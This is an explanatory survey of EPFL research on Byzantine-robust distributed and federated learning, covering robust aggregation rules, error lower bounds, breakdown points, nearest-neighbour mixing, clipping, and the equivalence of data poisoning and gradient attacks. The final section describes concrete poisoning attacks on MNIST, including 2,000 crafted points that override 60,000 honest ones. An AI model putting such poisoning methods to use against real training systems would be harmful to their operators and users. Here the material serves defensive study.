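# Robust learning from heterogeneous and poisoned data: the theory of EPFL's Distributed Computing Laboratory

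## The problem and the 2021 paper on learning without a trusted server

Distributed machine learning trains one model across many machines, usually by distributed gradient descent. The model has d parameters, and a loss function measures how badly it performs on given data. In each round, every worker (a machine or user that holds its own data) computes a gradient, a vector that describes how the loss on its data changes with each parameter. A central server combines the n workers' gradients into one, uses it to adjust the parameters slightly, and sends the updated model back. The data stay with the workers, so the method is attractive where privacy rules forbid pooling them.

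All this presumes honest workers. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all, and the usual assumption is a pessimistic one: up to f of the n workers are Byzantine, they see everything the others compute, and they collude. The remaining h = n − f are honest. (Data poisoning is a milder-looking attack, in which a worker follows the protocol but trains on data chosen to do harm.)

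The aggregation rule combines all the workers' vectors into one, commonly by taking their mean. If four honest workers send 1, 2, 3 and 4, their mean is 2.5, but one attacker who sends −60 brings the mean of all five numbers to −10. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that for every weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, a single attacker who knows the other vectors can make the result any vector they choose.

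Several rules are more robust. The median takes the middle value in each coordinate. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, scores each vector by its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and outputs the vector with the lowest score. Minimum-diameter averaging averages the n − f vectors whose largest pairwise distance is smallest.

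In the example, the trimmed mean discards −60 and 4 and returns 2, which is 0.5 below the honest average of 2.5. Had all four honest workers sent 2.5, the rule would have returned 2.5 whatever the attacker did. Minimum-diameter averaging recovers 2.5 exactly against −60, but an attacker who sends 0.5 instead joins the tightest group (0.5, 1, 2, 3) and pulls the result down to 1.625. Robust rules stop crude attacks, but the attacker can still exploit disagreement among the honest workers.

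This disagreement is called heterogeneity. The usual measure is a number G such that, at any model, the variance of the honest gradients (their average squared distance from their mean) is at most G². In the example, the variance is 1.25. In much of the later theory, researchers rate a rule by its squared error relative to this variance (the robustness coefficient κ) and look for the breakdown point, the share of attackers at which every guarantee fails.

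EPFL's Distributed Computing Lab, at the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, is a group of 10 to 20 doctoral students, postdocs and interns under Rachid Guerraoui, according to Academia Europaea's *Rachid Guerraoui*. Its work on heterogeneous data follows from the 2017 Krum paper, whose analysis assumed that the server never fails and that honest workers all sample from the same data.

### Learning as a form of agreement

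El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, studied learning without a server. Each node keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges vectors directly with the others, so a Byzantine node can send different vectors to different neighbours. The network is asynchronous, so messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive. A node therefore cannot distinguish a slow honest peer from a silent Byzantine one, and it can safely wait for only n − f vectors, some of which may come from attackers. The honest nodes' losses may differ, and they may be non-convex, as those of neural networks are. No method is guaranteed to find the global minimum of a non-convex function, so the aim is a model at which the gradient of the average honest loss is small.

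How small depends on how much the nodes differ, which the paper measures with K rather than G. K is the largest distance between any two honest nodes' gradients at the same model. It is always at least √2·G, and it can reach √(2h)·G when nearly all the variance comes from two nodes at opposite extremes. For the four honest numbers above, K is 3 and G is about 1.1. With a thousand nodes, K/G can approach 45, so a bound in K and a bound in G are not directly comparable.

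An algorithm achieves C-collaborative learning if, for any tolerance δ > 0 and any attack, it brings the honest nodes to models that

- lie within δ of one another, and
- have an average at which the gradient of the average honest loss has length at most (1 + δ)·C·K.

Both conditions hold in root mean square over the algorithm's randomness. If all honest nodes have the same data distribution, K is zero and the bound guarantees a point where the gradient is close to zero. Otherwise, C determines how much error the attackers can cause for a given amount of disagreement among the honest nodes.

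The paper's central idea is that this task is equivalent to a simpler one, called C-averaging agreement, that involves no learning. Each honest node starts with a vector, and the largest distance between any two of these vectors is their spread. For any number N, the algorithm must shrink the spread by a factor of 2^N while moving the average of the honest nodes' vectors by at most C times the original spread. Exact agreement, a classical problem in distributed computing, would be slower and is unnecessary here.

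El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply agreement to learning by running the agreement procedure twice in every training round. Each node first computes a gradient on a batch of its data. The nodes then run averaging agreement on the gradients, with N growing like the logarithm of the round number, and each takes a step along its resulting vector. These vectors still differ a little, which makes the nodes' models drift apart, so the nodes also run one short agreement (N = 1) on the models themselves. This halves the models' spread, so the new spread is at most half of the old spread plus half of what the last step added. The added part tends to zero as N grows, and so does the spread.

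The common direction must also reduce the loss. Once the batches are large enough to suppress sampling noise and the models are close together, the honest gradients have a spread of about K, so agreement shifts their average by at most about C·K. As long as the true gradient is longer than that, a step based on the shifted average still lowers the loss. Progress can stall only when the gradient's length has fallen to about C·K, which is what the definition requires.

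Conversely, a C-collaborative learning algorithm can make the nodes agree on an approximate average of vectors x₁, …, x_h. If node i has the loss ½‖θ − x_i‖², where θ stands for the model's parameters, its gradient is θ − x_i. Two nodes' gradients then differ by exactly the distance between their vectors, so K equals the spread of the inputs. The gradient of the average loss is θ minus the average of the x_i, so a model where this gradient has length at most C·K is within C·K of the true average. The learning guarantee already brings the nodes as close together as one likes. Since these losses are convex and very simple, the difficulty comes from the disagreement and the attackers, and neural networks don't add to it, at least by this measure.

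### What no algorithm can beat

Because of the equivalence, an impossibility proof for agreement is also one for learning. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use a property they call quasi-unanimity to show that no asynchronous algorithm can have a constant below 2f/h. Suppose 2f honest nodes hold the value 1 and the other honest nodes hold 0. The f Byzantine nodes also report 0, and the network delays the messages of f of the honest nodes that hold 1. A node holding 0 then receives n − f values, of which only f are 1. It cannot rule out that those f values come from the attackers and every honest node holds 0. In that case the spread would be zero and the only permissible output would be 0, so the node must output 0, and agreement forces the other honest nodes to do the same. But the honest average is 2f/h and the spread is 1, so the error is 2f/h times the spread. A synchronous network cannot withhold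 f honest messages, and the same argument gives a lower bound of f/h.

A similar scenario limits how many attackers any algorithm can tolerate. Suppose n = 3f, with f honest nodes holding 0, f honest nodes holding 1, and f attackers who report 0 to the first group and 1 to the second. If messages between the two honest groups are slow, each group receives only its own value and must output it, so the groups don't agree. Asynchronous averaging agreement therefore requires n ≥ 3f + 1.

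In the proof of the floor, the 2f nodes whose value vanished were honest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues caution that filtering outliers may discard minorities, people whose data are unusual but genuine. In the worked example at the start, the trimmed mean discarded the honest 4 along with the attacker's −60. A better filter can only partly solve this problem, because in the scenario above, any algorithm that meets its guarantee for a unanimous majority has to ignore a dissenting group of up to 2f honest nodes. Whether that is acceptable depends on who those nodes are. The error bounds don't address this, since they concern the average over all honest nodes.

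### Two algorithms and their constants

The paper gives two algorithms for averaging agreement. One repeats minimum-diameter averaging: in every round each node waits for n − f vectors, picks the n − 2f of them that lie closest together, and replaces its own vector with their mean. The node received at least that many honest vectors, so the group it picks cannot be wider than the honest spread. Any Byzantine vector inside the group is therefore near honest ones. Two nodes' groups overlap in at least h − 4f honest vectors, and counting the vectors they do not share shows that one round multiplies the spread by at most 4f/(h − f). That factor is below 1 only if h > 5f, hence the algorithm's requirement that n ≥ 6f + 1. Each round also moves the honest average a little, by an amount proportional to the current spread. Summing these shifts as the spread shrinks gives the constant

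C = f(3h − 2f) / (h(h − 5f)).

With few attackers this is close to 3f/h, one and a half times the floor.

The other algorithm combines the trimmed mean with reliable broadcast, a protocol in which nodes cross-check what each sender sent, so that two honest nodes never accept different vectors from the same sender. The algorithm works whenever n ≥ 3f + 1, which is the best possible bound. Its constant is 4f/√h. The square root comes from trimming each coordinate separately. Different honest nodes can hold the extreme values in different coordinates, so the box that encloses all the honest vectors can have a diagonal of the order of √h times the largest distance between any two of them.

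For two attackers (f = 2) the guaranteed constants compare as follows.

| Nodes (n) | Minimum-diameter averaging | Reliable broadcast with trimmed mean | Asynchronous floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 0.36 |
| 15 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.067 | 0.81 | 0.041 |
| 1000 | 0.006 | 0.25 | 0.004 |

With two attackers, minimum-diameter averaging needs at least 13 nodes. Its guarantee is worse than the trimmed-mean algorithm's at 13 nodes but better at 15. By 1,000 nodes, its guarantee is close to the lower bound, while the trimmed-mean algorithm's is about sixty times that bound.

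That closeness depends on attackers being rare. If they make up a tenth of all nodes, the constant of minimum-diameter averaging stays near 0.69 however large the network grows, which is about three times the floor. It grows without bound as the share of attackers approaches one sixth. The trimmed-mean constant is worse at a fixed share, because it grows with the square root of the number of nodes.

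A constant above 1 is a weak guarantee, because a node can achieve a constant of 1 by training alone. If it trains until its own gradient is zero, the average honest gradient at its model is at most K long, since no other honest node's gradient differs from its own by more than K. With thirteen nodes and two attackers, both algorithms give a weaker guarantee than that. They do produce a common model, which isolated training would not, and nodes with little data have reasons to collaborate that a bound on expected losses does not capture. The bounds are also worst cases, and actual runs may do much better.

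Computation is another obstacle. In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues considered picking the subset with the smallest diameter, but rejected it because its running time is exponential, so they designed Krum instead. With a thousand nodes and two attackers, a node that checks every candidate group has about half a million to check. With ten attackers, there are more than 10²³. Attackers must therefore be rare for the algorithm to be both accurate and practical to run.

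The experiments in the 2021 paper leave most of this untested. El-Mhamdi and colleagues set f = 1. They studied convergence with 7 nodes, the minimum for minimum-diameter averaging, and throughput with 10 nodes, measuring how much the robust algorithms slow training. They describe no attack in either set of experiments. The experiments therefore measure the overhead of the protection, and the evidence that it works comes from the proofs.

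### Later work

Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) did run attacks in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, where they compared minimum-diameter averaging with other methods. The test was mild, with only one Byzantine client among 10 that held differently distributed data. When the attacker reversed the sign of its gradient, methods based on the geometric median held up better than minimum-diameter averaging and other methods based on the mean. Their own algorithm confines each node's output to a box guaranteed to lie within the range of the honest values, and aims for the geometric median within that box. It exceeded 78% accuracy in every setting they tried. They also proved that if the geometric median replaces the mean in minimum-diameter averaging, the nodes may never converge.

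A second paper from the same group, *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025), argues that measuring error against the honest spread, as the 2021 definition does, describes only the worst inputs. Cambus and colleagues instead take the averages of all groups of n − f received vectors, any of which might be the honest group, and draw the smallest ball that contains these averages. An algorithm's score is its distance from the true average divided by the ball's radius. On easy inputs the ball is small, so an inaccurate algorithm scores badly. They acknowledge, however, that a bad answer can still score well. In the example with −60, the ball stretches from −13.5 to 2.5, and an algorithm that returned its centre, −5.5, would get a respectable score of 1 for a terrible answer. They therefore also require the output to stay inside the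 box of honest values, and prove lower and upper bounds for algorithms that meet this requirement. Those bounds carry over to networks without a server, but for exact agreement, which is a more demanding task than the 2021 one.

In the 2021 scheme, every node sends vectors to every other, so traffic grows with n². The lab's follow-up, *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025), reduces this traffic by having each node fetch the models of s randomly chosen peers in each round and combine them with a robust rule. Nodes fetch models because attackers who could push their own would reach every honest node in every round. Since peers are chosen at random, the proportion of attackers in a sample is usually close to their proportion in the network. A sample size that grows with log n is enough to keep honest nodes in the majority in every sample throughout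 training, with high probability, so total traffic grows as n log n.

The method reduces communication mainly in large networks. With a tenth of the nodes Byzantine, a thousand rounds and a 99% guarantee, the paper's sufficient condition is met with about 590 peers per node in a network of a thousand, and about 800 in a network of a million. In experiments on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, with up to 20% attackers, the method came close to the accuracy of all-to-all exchange with much less communication.

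This does not improve on the 2021 constants, because El Mrini and colleagues assume a global clock. In their synchronous setting, the squared gradient settles at the order of the attackers' share of a sample times G², the variance measure, where the earlier paper had K. Researchers outside the lab have also used the 2021 results. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) builds on averaging agreement, implemented with minimum-diameter averaging, for agents that learn by trial and error without a server.

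## How accurate robust learning can be when workers' data differ

With a trusted server, attackers can no longer send different vectors to different workers. The server still has to estimate the average of the honest vectors without knowing which vectors are honest. In two papers from 2023, Guerraoui's group worked out how accurate this estimate can be and how much its error harms the trained model.

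### Rating an aggregation rule

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give the exact definition of the robustness coefficient κ. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, x_n and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖x_i − x̄_S‖²,

where x̄_S is the average of the group. The inequality has to hold for every group, since any of them might be the honest one.

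No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1. As in the 2021 lower bound, the rule must return 0 because the zeros could be the whole honest group. But the honest group could also consist of the f ones and n − 2f of the zeros. Its average is then f/(n − f) and its variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)², so the squared error of the answer 0 is f/(n − 2f) times the variance. If a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, κ is at least 0.125.

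The trimmed mean has a κ of the same order as the floor when the attackers' share is bounded below one half, but the median, the geometric median and Krum do not. Suppose half of the honest workers send −1, the other half send +1, and one attacker sends +1. The honest workers' average is 0 and their variance is 1, but all three rules return the majority value, 1, so their κ is at least 1 however many honest workers there are.

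Measuring disagreement by variance also improves the error bound for the trimmed mean. In the 2021 analysis, trimming each coordinate separately introduced a factor that grew with √h. That factor disappears here because the squared error and the variance are both sums over coordinates, so a bound that holds in each coordinate also holds for the whole vector.

The coefficient carries over directly to training. In robust gradient descent the server uses F in place of the mean and otherwise trains as usual. Assume that the average honest loss is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at most L times as fast as the model, and let the step size be 1/L. One step then changes the loss by at most

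(‖aggregation error‖² − ‖true gradient‖²) / 2L.

The squared error is at most κG², so the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most κG² plus a term that shrinks like 1/T.

The server cannot observe the true gradient, so it outputs the model at which the aggregated gradient was smallest. Allouah and colleagues state an error bound of 4κG² + 4L(ℒ(θ₀) − ℒ*)/T for this model, where ℒ(θ₀) is the initial average honest loss and ℒ* its lowest possible value. The last step of their proof treats the true and aggregated gradients at this model as equal. Using the triangle inequality to account for their difference raises the long-run bound from 4κG² to 9κG². The bound is still proportional to κG². No algorithm can guarantee an error below ¼·f/(n − 2f)·G², so a rule whose κ is of order f/n is optimal up to a constant.

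### Mixing each vector with its neighbours

The paper's remedy for the weaker rules is nearest neighbor mixing (NNM), which the server applies before the rule itself:

1. It computes the distance between every pair of vectors.
2. For each vector, including those from attackers, it finds the n − f nearest ones, counting the vector itself.
3. It replaces the vector with the average of those n − f.
4. It applies an ordinary rule, such as the median, to the n averages.

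The pairwise distances make the cost O(dn²), the same as Krum's. The coordinate-wise median alone costs O(dn).

If four honest workers send 0, 2, 4 and 6, whose mean is 3, and an attacker sends 100, the median of the five numbers is 4. Mixing replaces each number with the average of the four numbers nearest to it, including itself. For each honest number, those four are the honest numbers, so it becomes 3. The attacker's number becomes 28, and the median is now 3.

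If the attacker sends 7, the median without mixing is again 4. With mixing, 0 and 2 still become 3, but 4, 6 and 7 each become 4.75, the average of their four nearest neighbours (2, 4, 6 and 7). The median is then 4.75, so mixing has made the error larger, because the attacker's value is close enough to the honest ones to be averaged with them.

Mixing can increase the error on particular inputs because its guarantee concerns only the worst case. For the median, the worst case is an even split among the honest values, and there mixing helps. Suppose the honest values are −1, −1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0, and an attacker sends 1. The median is 1. After mixing, the five values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the median is 0.5 and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.25.

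The general result is that if F has coefficient κ, then F after mixing has a coefficient

κ′ ≤ 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

To prove the bound, Allouah and colleagues compare the neighbours of an honest vector x_i with the honest group. The two sets are the same size, and each has at most f members that the other lacks. Any neighbour outside the honest group is at least as close to x_i as the honest vectors left out of the neighbours. The mixed vector's squared distance from the honest average is therefore at most 4f/(n − f) times the honest vectors' average squared distance from x_i. Averaged over all honest x_i, the latter distance is twice the variance, which gives the factor 8f/(n − f). This factor limits both the remaining spread of the mixed vectors, which F multiplies by up to κ, and the drift of their average, which adds the "+ 1".

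When attackers are rare, κ thus drops from a constant to order f/n, but the constant factors still matter. The table applies the paper's formulas, with r = f/(n − 2f), to a large network with 1% attackers and to the 17-worker network from the paper's experiments.

| Rule | Proven κ without mixing | 10 of 1,000 Byzantine: without → with mixing | 4 of 17 Byzantine: without → with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
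| Median, geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.1 → 0.41 | 8.3 → 23 |
| Krum (slightly adapted) | 6(1 + r) | 6.1 → 0.57 | 8.7 → 24 |
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.062 → 0.086 | 3.9 → 12 |
| Floor for any rule | r | 0.010 | 0.44 |

Mixing improves the proven bound for the median and Krum only when attackers make up less than about 9% of the workers, and it never improves the bound for the trimmed mean. These upper bounds may be loose, but they do not explain why mixing should help when almost a quarter of the workers are Byzantine.

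### The MNIST test and the case against Bucketing

It helped a great deal in experiments. Allouah and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. They drew each worker's mix of digits from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α = 0.1, so many workers had only a few kinds of digit. The workers sent running averages of their gradients, a standard way to reduce sampling noise.

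The attackers tried five strategies. Three altered the average honest vector by reversing its sign, rescaling it, or shifting it by a multiple of the honest standard deviation in each coordinate. For the rescaling and the shift, the attackers searched in every round for the size that did the most damage. The other two strategies were copying a single honest worker and computing gradients on wrong labels.

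The table gives each method's accuracy under whichever attack hurt it most. Without attackers, training reached 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With Bucketing | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

Each figure is the best accuracy at any point in training, averaged over five runs, so for every method it may be higher than the final accuracy. NNM was not always the most accurate. Under sign reversal, for instance, the geometric median reached 91% with Bucketing and 86% with NNM. But NNM was much more consistent across attacks, which matters more when the attack is not known in advance.

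Bucketing, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed in 2022, was the main earlier remedy for heterogeneity. The server shuffles the vectors, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and passes the averages to a robust rule. Averages of random groups usually differ less than single vectors, which makes robust aggregation easier.

Allouah and colleagues raise two objections to Bucketing. It reduces the variance only in expectation. If a shuffle happens to group identical vectors together, the averages are as spread out as the originals, and attackers can exploit such rounds. Bucketing can also multiply the share of corrupted inputs by up to the group size s, since a single attacker controls the average of its whole group. In the MNIST test, groups of two turned 17 vectors into 9 averages, of which the 4 attackers could corrupt 4, so the corrupted share could rise from 24% to 44%.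 With 6 or 8 attackers, the largest safe group size is 1, and Bucketing has no effect.

Bucketing reaches the optimal order of error in expectation, so the first objection concerns only the strength of its guarantee. The practical weakness also appeared on CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs. When 2 of 17 workers were Byzantine and the workers' data differed moderately, the standard-deviation attack kept the accuracy of Bucketing with the median or geometric median near 10%, the level of random guessing. The versions with NNM were far more accurate.

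### When disagreement grows with the gradient

All the guarantees so far assume that a single G bounds the variance of the honest gradients at every possible model. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that this assumption fails even for least-squares regression with two honest workers and one parameter θ. The loss on a data point (x₁, x₂) is ½(θx₁ − x₂)². One worker holds the point (1, 0), so its gradient is θ. The other holds (0, 1), so its gradient is always 0. The variance of the two gradients is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed bound once θ is large enough.

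They therefore adopt a looser condition from the literature on ordinary distributed learning. Honest losses satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if, at every model θ,

(1/h) Σ ‖∇ℒ_i(θ) − ∇ℒ_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇ℒ_H(θ)‖²,

where the sum runs over the honest workers and ℒ_H is their average loss. The variance may now grow as the model moves away from the optimum. In the example, the average gradient is θ/2 and its square is θ²/4, exactly the variance, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

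B depends on how unevenly the losses curve. For convex losses, the condition always holds with B² = 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the greatest curvature of any honest worker's loss and μ measures how steeply the average loss rises away from its minimum. A smaller value sometimes works. In the example, the formula gives B² = 3, but B² = 1 is enough.

### The breakdown point

For an honest majority, earlier theory had promised some guarantee with anything up to half of the workers Byzantine. Under the new condition, Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a finite error unless

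f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

Below this breakdown point, the squared gradient that an algorithm can guarantee is at least

¼ · f·G² / (n − (2 + B²)f).

With n = 20, f = 4 and G = 1, the fraction without the factor ¼ behaves as follows.

| B² | Breakdown point | f·G² / (n − (2 + B²)f) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 |
| 3 | 20% | unbounded |

The proof uses three groups of workers with bowl-shaped losses. The first f workers have steep bowls with their minimum at a distant point z. The middle n − 2f have almost flat bowls centred at 0, and the last f have steep bowls centred at 0. In one scenario the last group is Byzantine, and the honest minimum is close to z because the flat losses hardly resist. In the other the first group is Byzantine, and the honest minimum is 0. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so it must give the same answer, and that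 answer is far from the honest minimum in at least one of them. (The attackers here send true gradients of ordinary losses, so they need no forged messages.)

The dissimilarity condition determines how far away z can be. If the flat bowls are completely flat, f honest workers have some gradient g and the other n − 2f have gradient 0, so the variance is (n − 2f)/f times the squared average gradient. When B² is at least this ratio, or equivalently f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²), the condition allows the bowls to be arbitrarily flat. As they flatten, z can move away without limit, and the error grows with it. When B² is smaller, the flat bowls must keep some curvature, which limits the distance to z and produces the finite floor.

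The result applies to the class of problems with a given G and B. Some problems in this class are this hard, but a particular dataset may be easier. A dataset may also satisfy the condition with several pairs of G and B, since a larger B often allows a smaller G.

In a test on MNIST, Allouah and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier with 10 honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, and 1 to 9 Byzantine workers that reversed the sign of the gradient. Trimmed mean, Krum, median and geometric median, each combined with NNM, all failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. The old limit of one half does not explain these failures, whereas a breakdown point of 25% corresponds to B² = 2. The match is suggestive, but the test covered only four related methods and one attack, so it cannot establish that every method would fail.

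### How much of the limit current methods reach

If κB² < 1, robust gradient descent achieves an average squared gradient of at most κG²/(1 − κB²), plus a vanishing term. With the ideal coefficient κ = f/(n − 2f), the condition becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and the error becomes f·G²/(n − (2 + B²)f). Both match the limits above, except for the constant in the error.

Allouah and colleagues know of no rule with the ideal coefficient. NNM comes within a constant factor of it, which is enough to achieve the optimal order of error but not the optimal breakdown point. At B² = 2, robust learning becomes impossible once 25% of workers are attackers, but the published constants guarantee convergence only up to about 6.7% for the trimmed mean alone and 4.5% for the trimmed mean with NNM. Neither the guarantee nor the impossibility result applies between these figures and 25%.

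The speed of training is also unsettled. When the average loss is strongly convex, the initial error shrinks by a factor of about e^(−(μ/L)(1 − κB²)) per round. Under this bound, training could take twice as long as it would without attackers if κB² is one half. Allouah and colleagues saw such a slowdown in experiments, but they leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid it.

### What clipping changes

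The experiments in *Fixing by Mixing* also clipped the server's inputs, shortening any vector above a chosen length (2 on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10). The paper mentions clipping in an appendix as a common technique that might also help robustness. A follow-up, *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the success of such robust learning methods had "unknowingly relied" on clipping.

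Clipping at a fixed length breaks (f, κ)-robustness. If all honest workers send the same vector, their variance is zero and the rule must return that vector, but clipping will have shortened it if it exceeds the fixed length. The follow-up's alternative, Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC), chooses the length based on the vectors received. The server sorts them by length and shortens the longest k = ⌊2f(n − f)/n⌋ to the length of the next one. With 17 workers, 4 of them attackers, it shortens six. Since k is at least f, the k + 1 longest vectors include an honest one, so no vector remains longer than the longest honest vector. ARC raises κ by at most 2f/(n − 2f), which at most triples it.

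Although ARC makes the theoretical guarantee slightly worse, it greatly improved accuracy in experiments, even for rules that already used NNM. On MNIST with 10 honest workers and extremely different data, a single attacker held the accuracy of the trimmed mean and the geometric median near 15% in the worst of five attacks. With ARC, both stayed above 85% against one or two attackers. On CIFAR-10, with 1 of 17 workers Byzantine and strongly differing data, ARC raised the geometric median's accuracy from 16% to 60%, compared with 70% for training without attackers.

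Allouah and colleagues attribute the gain to the starting point. The hardest cases behind the 2023 lower bound allow arbitrarily large gradients at the initial model. Assuming a known bound on the honest workers' gradients at that model excludes these cases, so ARC can achieve an error below the lower bound without contradicting the 2023 theorem. Under the same assumption, the breakdown point can rise from 1/(2 + B²) towards one half.

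The explanation fits one of their experiments, in which ARC's advantage disappeared as they made the initial model worse, although by then training without attackers was failing too. But the explanation does not account for the size of the gains. The theorem on beating the floor applies only when the attackers' share is just below the old breakdown point. At B² = 2, the share must be within one part in 1,440 of 25%, which is impossible with fewer than 1,440 workers, and the experiments had at most a few dozen. The paper acknowledges a gap between worst-case theory and practice, because methods with the same worst-case guarantee performed so differently.

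Comparing experiments across papers has also been difficult, because most researchers wrote their own test code with their own attacks and measures. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) provides an open-source library that includes NNM, Bucketing, fixed clipping and ARC. For each setting, it runs every attack on the user's list, records the best test accuracy during each run and reports the lowest of these figures. In the paper's example, the trimmed mean with clipping and NNM did well against an optimised standard-deviation attack but poorly against two others, so testing only the first attack would have overstated its robustness.

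The library makes comparisons fairer, but they don't provide worst-case guarantees. Its optimised attacks are designed to move the aggregate as far as possible from the honest average in the current round. An attacker who planned over the whole of training might do more damage.

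## Whether poisoned data is as dangerous as arbitrary messages

Byzantine workers can send any vector and see every other worker's message. In 2022, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues objected that such attackers are unrealistic in practical federated learning, where users' devices train a shared model on data that stay on each device. An operator may control the software that computes the gradients, but not what users write, like or label. If users who can only corrupt their own data do far less harm than Byzantine workers, protection against arbitrary messages may not be worthwhile.

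Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, answered that in one class of learning systems the two threats reach the same outcomes. They distinguish three attacks by what the attacker controls:

- In a gradient attack, the attacker sends any vector that the server would accept and can change it in every round.
- In a model attack, the attacker fixes a local model of its choice and computes its messages from that model as the protocol demands.
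- In data poisoning, the attacker chooses only its dataset and then follows the protocol.

Data poisoning is the hardest of these attacks to detect. The attacker can hand over its whole dataset and prove that it computed everything correctly. Where no ground truth exists, as in content moderation, it can also claim that the data reflect its honest opinion.

### The equivalence theorem

The result concerns personalised federated learning, in which each user i has a local model θ_i and the server keeps a global model ρ. Training minimises

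Σ ℒ_i(θ_i) + λ Σ ‖ρ − θ_i‖².

The first sum measures how badly the local models fit their users' data, and the second penalises distance from the global model. Users with little data rely on the global model, while users with a lot of data can mostly ignore it. As λ goes to infinity, the method becomes ordinary training of one shared model.

The main assumption is local PAC* learning, a variant of "probably approximately correct" learning that ignores computing time. Suppose a user labels data according to a preferred model, perhaps with some noise. The assumption requires that, whatever data the others supply, the user's local model comes as close as desired to the preferred one, with probability as high as desired, once the user has supplied enough data.

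Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this property for linear and logistic regression when ℒ_i sums the losses on a user's data points instead of averaging them. Each new point then gives the user's data more weight against the pull of the global model. The property rewards honest participation, but it also lets an attacker teach the system any local model by labelling enough data with that model.

The theorem also assumes convex losses and a constant step size. Under its assumptions, a gradient attack whose messages converge can bring the global model to a given target if and only if poisoned datasets can bring the model arbitrarily close to that target.

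Suppose ten honest users have so much data that their local models θ_i hardly move, and these models average 0. An eleventh user wants the global model ρ to be 1. At ρ = 1, the honest users' gradients 2λ(1 − θ_i) add up to 20λ, so training stops there only if the attacker's message settles at −20λ. A local model of 11 produces this message, since 2λ(1 − 11) = −20λ. The attacker can therefore replace the gradient attack with a model attack.

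The attacker can replace the model attack with poisoned data by supplying enough data consistent with a local model of 11. Local PAC* learning implies that the system learns a local model close to 11, and a continuity argument shows that the global model ends up close to 1. The converse is simpler, because a poisoner who follows the protocol also sends a sequence of gradients.

The theorem compares what the two attacks can achieve, without accounting for the resources they need. It allows any amount of poisoned data, and it does not imply that either attack succeeds against a given system.

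### What poisoning makes impossible

Because of the equivalence, impossibility results for Byzantine attacks also apply to poisoning. Farhadkhani and colleagues consider algorithms that keep the global model within C·Δ of the average of the honest users' preferred models, where Δ is the largest distance between any two of these models. Even with unlimited honest data, no algorithm can guarantee this if half or more of the users are malicious, and C must be at least f/(n − f). The 2021 paper gave the same lower bound for averaging agreement in synchronous networks.

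The argument behind the lower bound on κ also applies here, with preferred models of 0 and 1 in place of the workers' vectors. In both of its scenarios, every dataset could have come from an honest user, so inspecting the data does not help.

With one attacker among eleven users, this floor is only a tenth of Δ. In the earlier example, the attacker could move the global model by 1 even if all ten honest users agreed exactly, so a better algorithm could have avoided most of the damage.

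### The MNIST attack

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested one attacker against 10 honest users, each with 6,000 MNIST images. The attacker wanted the global model to label every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2 and so on, which would reduce its accuracy to zero. With the squared penalty, a gradient attack achieved this. The researchers then converted the attack into poisoned data, and 2,000 poisoned points were enough to override the 60,000 honest ones.

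Some of the poisoned images had pixel values outside the valid range, which a server could check. A version of the attack that used only valid images was equally effective but needed far more data. There is a similar trade-off in linear regression, where a single data point can steer the global model to any target. The size of that point grows with the number of users, so simple outlier detection might catch it. An attacker who uses points of ordinary size needs many more of them, and the number grows like n².

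Much of the weakness comes from the squared penalty, which makes a local model pull harder the further it is from the global model. With the unsquared penalty λ‖ρ − θ_i‖, no user's pull can exceed λ, and the server can reject any gradient longer than λ as impossible. In the example, the attacker's pull of λ could no longer outweigh ten honest users at 0. If the local models are fixed, the global model becomes their geometric median instead of their mean.

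In the MNIST test, the gradient attack failed against the unsquared penalty. This penalty puts the same cap on the influence of gradient attacks and poisoned data, because poisoned data can affect the global model only through the attacker's local model.

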